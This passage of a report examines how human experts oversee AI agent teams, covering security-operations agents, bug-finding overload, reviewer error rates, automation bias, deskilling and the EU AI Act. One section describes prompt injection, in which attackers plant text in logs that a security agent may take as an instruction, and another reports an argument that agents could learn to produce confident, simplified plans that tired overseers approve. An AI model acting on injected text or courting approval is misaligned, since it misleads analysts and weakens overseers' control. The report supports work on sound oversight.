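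Most interviewees also thought models should lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. This would make missed attacks less likely, but it could bring back the overload that agents are supposed to relieve, as GPT-5-mini's results show.

The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, and much of the discussion was about general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about and which safeguards they have adopted, but not of how often over-reliance has caused a SOC to miss an attack.

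### Attackers who write the evidence, and the cost of waiting

The logs and emails that a security agent reads contain text from outsiders, some of whom may be attackers. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model may mistake for an instruction. Thurner and colleagues did not include prompt injection in their list of risks, but many practitioners brought it up themselves, and one warned that no reliable defense existed. Money launderers also try to make their records look innocent, but prompt injection targets the agent that reads the records as well as the person who relies on the agent.

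Read-only tools, such as the Companion's, limit the damage, but an agent could still write a misleading report. Analysts therefore need access to the original logs, and they should be especially cautious when an agent concludes that an alert is harmless based on text an outsider could have written. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that workflows like theirs need protection against such manipulation. Neither they nor Banstola and colleagues report testing their agents against it.

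Security decisions are also urgent, because an attacker already inside a network can do more harm while a report waits for approval. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late was riskier than acting on a model's mistake, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated action too risky, and a manager pointed out that wrongly isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain would disrupt the business.

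IMDA's advice to put approval gates before high-stakes or irreversible steps helps reconcile these views. An agent could lock an ordinary account immediately and have an analyst review the decision soon afterwards, but it would need approval before isolating a critical server. Some companies already automate part of the response. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company used a language model to help handle "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. That chief and others argued that they have no choice but to automate because there are so many alerts. The number of alerts also limits how many approval gates a SOC can staff.

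### When agents find more than people can check

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software so that developers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Finding flaws differs from investigating alerts, but in both cases a specialist has to decide whether each finding is real and how serious it is, and then someone has to act on it.

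By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model was much better at finding real flaws than at judging how severe they were.

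Each check takes considerable work. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, then have to design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a high or critical flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Others asked for reports without the usual checks, so they get the information sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

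The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from a later version published by Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
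| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Some delay is normal, since developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The dashboard may also undercount patches, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic described people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws as the bottleneck.

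Outside counts are less favorable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings by November, with only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September and could not explain it. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Both counts still show far more reports than fixes.

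Garrity also compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that uses Claude's ratings to decide what to review first may spend much of its time on flaws that the maintainers consider less serious.

Incorrect reports use up the same people's time. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. That is a much worse result than the 90.6% that reviewers accepted in May, but it comes from a single project. The burden often falls on unpaid volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation's security team, which coordinates reports of flaws in many JavaScript projects, paused its routine work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give people a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter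 #017*).

Companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own code patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after the launch of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code directly, while open-source flaws usually have to go through outside reviewers and volunteer maintainers.

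## Does expert review catch the mistakes?

A reviewer can fail by missing a fault or by changing correct work for the worse. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that keeping a human in the loop assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which isn't always true. Whether review improves the agents' work depends on how often the reviewer makes each kind of error and how many faults there are to find.

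### When review removes more faults than it adds

Let p be the share of the agents' outputs that are faulty, h the reviewer's catch rate and f the false-correction rate. The reviewer fixes a share p × h of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − p) × f. Review therefore lowers the number of faults only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose a team of agents writes 1,000 case summaries and 50 of them are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty summaries fixes 30. If the same reviewer makes false corrections to 4% of the 950 sound summaries, they spoil 38. The review therefore raises the number of faulty summaries from 50 to 58.

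The break-even fault rate is f / (f + h), which is 6.25% for this reviewer. If 10% of the summaries were faulty, the reviewer would fix 60 and spoil 36. So a reviewer can go from useful to harmful just because the agents get better. This may partly explain why physicians' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did more harm than good.

A stricter reviewer usually catches more faults but also rejects more sound work, so telling reviewers to be stricter doesn't necessarily help. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the reviewer has to get better at telling good work from bad, which takes knowledge, evidence or time.

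Counting faults also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that 5 of the 50 faulty summaries have serious faults, each as harmful as 20 minor ones, and that the reviewer introduces only minor faults. Without review, the total harm is 145 units (45 minor faults plus 5 × 20). If the reviewer catches 60% of both kinds, the total falls to 96, so review is worthwhile even though it leaves more faulty summaries than before. But if all 30 of the faults caught are minor, the total rises to 153. The overall catch rate is 60% in both cases, so an organization also needs to know which faults its reviewers catch.

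### Faults that get harder to see

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as AI improves, because the obvious ones disappear first. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 801 volunteers and four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photos. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at one of three security settings, and three showed the same person. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the people in the remaining ones look more alike.

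The volunteers accepted under 10% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They also failed to recognize a third of the true matches. At those rates, review at the strictest setting would reduce total errors only if more than about 30% of the matches were false.

That is probably too pessimistic for real use. The volunteers had no training, and the researchers chose difficult pairs, both matching and non-matching. Most pairs showed different people, so the volunteers may also have leaned toward answering "different." A police force might also accept many rejected true matches, each of which requires another check, to avoid one wrongful arrest.

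The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the strictest setting, the share of false matches that volunteers accepted was nearly twice as high for one algorithm as for another. If agent teams differ in the same way, a hospital choosing between two equally accurate teams should test which team's mistakes its physicians are better at catching.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About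 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

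The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but the design can't isolate that effect because no group worked without AI. On the three altered cases, one group had correct advice and the other had incorrect advice. The gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice, so incorrect advice probably lowered the physicians' scores by less than 14 points compared with having no advice.

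An earlier experiment did compare how the same radiologists performed with correct and wrong advice, and it found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so even the experts were wrong more often than right. The AI was simulated and the radiologists had been given reason to trust it, so the size of the effect could differ in practice.

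Pathologists have resisted wrong advice much better in some studies:

- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments of whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%. The experts switched to the AI's side 67 times. That corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger.
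- In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting its error clearly harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of them.

These percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of the wrong advice. In the lung trial, the 12 harmful cases are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the AI was wrong, which is still far better than the radiologists did.

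Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who received an AI-written report on the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, so they don't seem to have copied the AI's content wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show how the physicians responded when the AI was wrong.

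### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Citations can make advice more useful but its errors more dangerous. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, looked at CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer.

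The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers of cases, and the misleading citations may have appeared on harder questions. Still, physicians who gave up a correct answer had usually looked at the evidence and misjudged it, so telling them to check the sources would not have been enough.

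We can also use the paper's counts to treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of these, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67, a false-correction rate of 10%. Although CORA helped the physicians, 128 of their final answers were wrong, compared with 92 if they had always accepted CORA's.

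This may be partly because the questions came from public collections that CORA's language model could have seen in training. When CORA used another model from the same family on open-ended questions based on newer case reports, it was right only 62% of the time. If the physicians' two rates stayed the same on these questions, the physicians would fix about twice as many errors as they caused. An organization therefore can't tell whether expert review will help on new cases from a benchmark the model may have seen in training.

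### Experts who check a team of agents

None of the experiments so far involved a team of agents with separate roles. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes such a team, although in education, where its three agents score teaching videos. One watches the video and lists possible errors, another uses the list to score accuracy and coverage, and the third plays the intended student and scores everything else.

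Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the agents' scores and reasons and could revise their ratings. The researchers had planted wrong scores among the real ones. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors used in the analysis and objected to 10% of the sound scores. They rarely changed their own ratings, which limited the harm a wrong score could do.

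Real errors might be harder to catch than the planted ones, because every planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale, and the researchers dropped any that an expert could not have checked against the video.

The table applies the break-even formula to the three studies that allow it. For EduPanel, it assumes that every objection leads to a change.

| Study | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Review reduces errors if the fault rate is above |
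|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Dong and colleagues, teaching experts | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers, strictest setting | 79% | 33% | 30% |

Few hospitals or banks would knowingly use agents that are wrong a fifth of the time. If their experts performed like the people in these studies, review would add more errors than it removed. But none of these reviewers could look up a patient's record, call a customer or ask the agents for more evidence, all of which should improve both rates. The studies also count every error equally.

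### Do people and AI do better together?

Research on human-AI collaboration supports this. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasizes that the result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

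Newer research suggests that the problem persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In a randomized trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues similarly found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but that physicians with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

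The new analysis is less certain than its size suggests. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average may not apply to any particular profession. One finding relevant to agent teams is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

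People with good advice do worse than the advice itself, partly because they often reject it when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial judgment, the person mostly kept that judgment. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

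Berger and colleagues propose that an expert and the AI judge each case independently, with a second expert deciding when they disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The method would therefore be a poor choice where the AI's mistakes are especially dangerous.

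### How agents may wear down their overseers

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, while an expert may supervise agents every working day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the job itself makes people worse at it. Their argument has three main parts:

- Agents produce long, dense records faster than anyone can read them.
- Agents keep asking for permission, until the overseer stops paying attention to what they are approving. This is known as approval fatigue.
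- An overseer who mostly watches loses track of what is happening, and is then unprepared when something goes wrong.

They add that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If developers count approvals as successes when training the next model, it may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that tired people approve.

The evidence for these claims varies. Research on older kinds of automation supports the claim about loss of awareness. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over, and experiments in the 1990s examined the same problem. We can reasonably expect a similar problem with AI agents, but this is an inference from the older research.

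The evidence for approval fatigue is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a post by Anthropic about its coding agent, a working paper, a website by an anonymous author, and a 2013 study of people supervising several drones. The drone study concerned boredom and distraction, which usually come from having too little to do, whereas approval fatigue comes from too many requests. These sources make the problem plausible, but they can't show how quickly it affects a physician or investigator, or how many errors it causes. The researchers present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of a model that developed this way.

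Much of the newer evidence comes from programming. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts such as trusting that an agent would follow its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Physicians have no equivalent tests to run on a diagnosis, so they may take different shortcuts. Other evidence concerns chatbots and single agents. Supervising a whole team should be harder still. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives some support for this by listing the risk that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene, but it doesn't measure how experts perform.

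Mitchell and colleagues also argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Whether people will adapt is still an open question, because the security analysts who used the Companion still disagreed with a third of its verdicts, though only a few experienced analysts used it and only for three months.

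An organization can measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in the agents' output. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If screeners or physicians start missing planted errors late in a shift, they need a break or less work. Planted errors don't show whether the changes reviewers make are correct, so a second expert would also have to check a sample of those changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

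### What average accuracy leaves out

Some physicians have concluded from results like these that review should eventually end. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and technology investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working with AI. According to Medical Economics, they based this partly on evidence that people working with AI do worse than AI alone where AI is consistently better than people. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the two expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that physicians have to stay in the loop and that diagnosis is only part of practicing medicine.

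The accuracy results seriously weaken the case for review as a way of catching errors, but these experiments did not measure review's other purposes.

Expert review can be valuable for accountability even when the reviewer catches few faults. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible. A patient or customer then has someone who must explain the decision, and the organization has a reason to correct what went wrong. But the reviewer may unfairly take the blame for errors that nobody could have found in the time allowed. Axios reports that liability for AI errors in medicine remains largely unresolved.

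Experts also know things that are not in the record, as the university's security analysts and the clinicians preparing for tumor boards did. An experiment that gives the physician and the AI the same written case can't measure the value of that knowledge. An agent team may have a higher fault rate in real work than in a test because it lacks this knowledge, which makes review more worthwhile.

Finally, review can stop rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe and reviewers stop half of these, average accuracy improves by 0.005 percentage points. That is far too little for any of the trials above to detect, but it could justify the whole cost of review. Reviewers may be least alert to faults they almost never see, though, so an organization shouldn't assume that they would stop even half.

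The result also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. In the example of 1,000 summaries, the reviewer introduced faults into 38 sound summaries by rewriting them. If the reviewer could only hold a summary and request a second check, most of those 38 mistakes would probably cause delays rather than new faults, and the reviewer could still block a dangerous summary.

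## What must the overseer know?

An expert who oversees a team of agents needs four kinds of knowledge:

- knowledge of the field, such as which drugs treat a condition and at what dose;
- knowledge of the local case, meaning the particular patient, customer or computer network, and how the organization works;
- knowledge of how the agents fail, including which records they can't read and which mistakes they tend to repeat;
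- knowledge of the limits of their own competence, so that they recognize when to ask someone else.

Suppose a cardiologist reviews a treatment plan that a team of agents drafted for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The plan recommends the full dose of a blood thinner and lists the patient's kidney function as normal. The cardiologist knows that poor kidney function would call for a lower dose, so the full dose looks right. But that result is from a test done eight months ago. Another hospital got a much worse result last week, and the agent that collects test results can't search that hospital's records.

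Knowing more cardiology would not reveal this fault. A physician who had talked to the patient might know about the other hospital, and one who knew which records the agent could search might check the date of the test. If the plan also changed the patient's epilepsy medicine, the cardiologist would have to realize that a neurologist should check that part.

### What experts know that agents don't, and the reverse

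Gaps in local knowledge can be hard to spot because the agents' work may be correct by general standards. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI system answers questions about regulations. The system finds the right documents and writes coherent answers, but the firm's experts notice that caveats are missing and that some ambiguities need human judgment. An answer may also follow a policy that the firm has since changed. Much of what the experts know is tacit, and Ruppert of FINRA warned that agents lack this kind of knowledge.

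Gren and Dobslaw want experts to specify and test AI systems from the start, and to turn each fault they find in use into a new test. They report that a system typically needs three to five rounds of correction to meet the experts' standards. They base this on their own experience with companies and don't compare the results with those of other methods.

They also found it difficult to recruit experts who know enough about the technology to do this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, seen during 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors. The team asked teaching experts to help write criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The experts struggled because they knew little about AI, and they grew tired of the repetitive tasks. This was one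 small project, and the experts were helping to build the chatbot, not supervising it in use.

An overseer benefits from knowing which records each agent can read, what it does when information is missing, and which mistakes it has made before. This is more useful than understanding how a language model works internally, which an overseer probably doesn't need. For example, an analyst who knows that the Companion once mistook background information in an alert for a finding can check for the same mistake in later reports. Without such specific knowledge, people rely on poor signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy.

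The same paper warns that experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. They may know enough to follow the agent's explanation but not enough to see what is wrong with it. A team of agents makes overreliance more likely, because its work can easily extend beyond the overseer's specialty.

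### When no single expert covers the whole case

Tumor boards exist because no physician is an expert in every part of cancer care. A team of agents can have a role for each specialty, but the person who oversees it can't be an expert in all of them. An organization could have a specialist review each agent's part, but this takes several people's time, and someone still has to check that the parts fit together.

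A specialist can sometimes rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In the tumor board meeting described earlier, the radiation oncologist could reject more radiation because of the dose the patient had already received, without knowing which treatment was best. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how accurate an AI system is.

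Partitioned human supervision is a method for multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the software picks one specialist at random, who says whether the option in their field is the answer. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer, as when a cardiologist is sure that a disease is not cardiovascular but can't say what it is.

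To estimate accuracy from the "no" responses alone, let K be the number of options, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of the AI's answers that the specialists ruled out. The calculation considers two cases:

- When the AI is right, which happens with probability A, a reliable specialist never rules out its answer.
- When the AI is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it is the one the AI chose.

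Therefore

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × q

Nobody has to know the correct answer to any of the questions to estimate the AI's accuracy. If each question has four options and the specialists ruled out 5% of the AI's answers, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Yin and colleagues write the formula using the share of answers that the specialists did not rule out, which gives 3 × 0.95 − 2, also 85%.

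The formula works only if the wrong option that the specialists rule out is picked at random. If they always ruled out an absurd option that the AI would never choose, q would be zero and the AI would seem to be right every time. The specialists also have to be reliable. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 85%, but specialists wrongly reject the correct option in 10% of the cases where the software asks them about it. If these errors are unrelated to the AI's own, the estimate falls to about 77%.

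The estimate is also less precise than one based on known answers. With 300 "no" responses and 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for 300 known answers. Matching that precision would take about 3.4 times as many "no" responses.

### How the estimates performed

Yin and colleagues tried the method on questions with known answers. They generated the specialists' responses from those answers, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether real specialists can reliably rule out options.

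On questions from US medical licensing exams, the model's accuracy as estimated from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its accuracy on the full set of questions. Individual estimates were less exact, with a typical standard deviation of 2.7 points.

The researchers also tried tasks whose options resemble professional specialties. In one, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. In another, it used a Japanese company's financial report to identify which of 16 industries the company belonged to. The table shows the estimated accuracy and the typical standard deviation of a single estimate, in percentage points.

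| Task | From correct answers | From ruled-out options | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
| Company reports, 496 in the dataset | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Company reports, 3,269 in the dataset | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |

Ruled-out options worked well for the medical abstracts. For the smaller set of company reports, they were almost useless on their own, because there were many options and the model was usually wrong. Combining ruled-out options with correct answers gave the most precise estimate in all three cases.

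Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide software that searches for better ways to arrange agents. The arrangements it found did better than hand-designed ones on three datasets. But the researchers scored candidates in two ways and reported whichever worked better, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

The method estimates average accuracy, so it is better suited to auditing a team of agents than to approving individual cases. When a question has four options, ruling out a wrong one at random catches only a third of the agents' wrong answers. In a live case, asking the specialist whose field matches the agents' answer would make more sense. If the agents diagnose heart disease, a cardiologist can confirm or reject that diagnosis.

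Asking about a random option is still useful for an audit, because the specialists don't need to see the AI's answer, so it can't influence them, and an organization can reuse their responses to test other systems. But many professional tasks have no fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into lists, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product to rule out their part as the source of a fault. It would be difficult to make such a list for a treatment plan or a report on suspected money laundering, which can be wrong in many ways at once.

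### Does skill fade when machines do the work?

Experts who mostly review an AI's work may lose some of the skill they need to check it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to help spot growths.

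The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the physicians kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived. The 19 physicians averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the physician found an adenoma |
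|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that physicians who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers see the drop as "a genuine change in behavior" because it appeared at several centers and among most of the physicians.

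The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colon cancer screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could have lowered detection by leaving physicians tired or short of time. That is possible, but these figures leave out the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the total workload may have risen much less.

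The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. This could explain why detection with the tool on was no higher than before the tool arrived. Another explanation is that the physicians' skill had declined and the tool made up for only part of the loss. The study can't show which explanation is right.

Some of the drop may also be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centers where it had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the most worrying growths) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so there is no sign that physicians missed more of them. But because these growths were rare, the study could easily have failed to detect a small change.

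Osmani also doubts that such experienced physicians could lose their skill in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but an overseer who has stopped looking carefully will miss faults whatever the cause.

Other evidence is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which physicians moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which they detected fewer breast cancers when they expected help from AI. These experiments suggest that AI changes people's attention, but they don't show that skill fades over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well they could judge someone else's essay.

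The Polish study concerned one detection tool, not a team of agents, and it did not test how well physicians notice an AI's mistakes. But a physician who can no longer find an adenoma unaided probably can't notice one that the AI has missed. According to the paper on AI agents, people who use AI while learning a task may also never develop the skill. An organization that has agents do all the routine work would then need another way to train its next overseers.

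### Remedies and how well they work

One remedy is for experts to do some cases without AI, but this may not be enough. In the Polish study, physicians did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period without the tool, and detection still fell, though it might have fallen further without this practice. Practice might work better with feedback, since a physician who misses an adenoma during an ordinary colonoscopy usually doesn't find out.

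*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotation, mainly to protect overseers' attention. To preserve their skill as well, rotation would have to include time doing the work. An investigator who switches from reviewing one team's reports to reviewing another's still gets no practice writing them.

Even an expert whose skills are intact may not know where the agents go wrong, and training on known failures could help with that. General training may not be enough. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had taken a course on AI but still did worse when given flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Practice on the mistakes of the agents that experts oversee might work better, but the trial did not test that.

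Budzyń and colleagues suggest two other remedies: AI that explains its suggestions, and "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion. One such technique is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The physicians who used CORA did this, but they still gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Answering independently first may preserve skill even if it doesn't prevent that mistake.

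Neither paper tests its proposed remedies. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same physicians would work under different conditions in random order. A hospital or bank could run a simpler test. It would regularly give some overseers cases to work without AI, with feedback, and after several months compare the share of errors they catch with their colleagues' share.

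### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for the overseer's knowledge between the provider of a high-risk system and the organization that deploys it. Under Article 14, as published by the European Commission, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
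- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that deployers must also give them proper support. Authority and support matter because even a knowledgeable expert may hesitate to disagree with the AI. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, says people who wrongly overrule an AI may have to defend their decision, so agreeing with it can feel safer.

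Neither article sets minimum qualifications or training, or specifies who is competent to oversee a team that spans several specialties. Article 14 requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are possible exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum.

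These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

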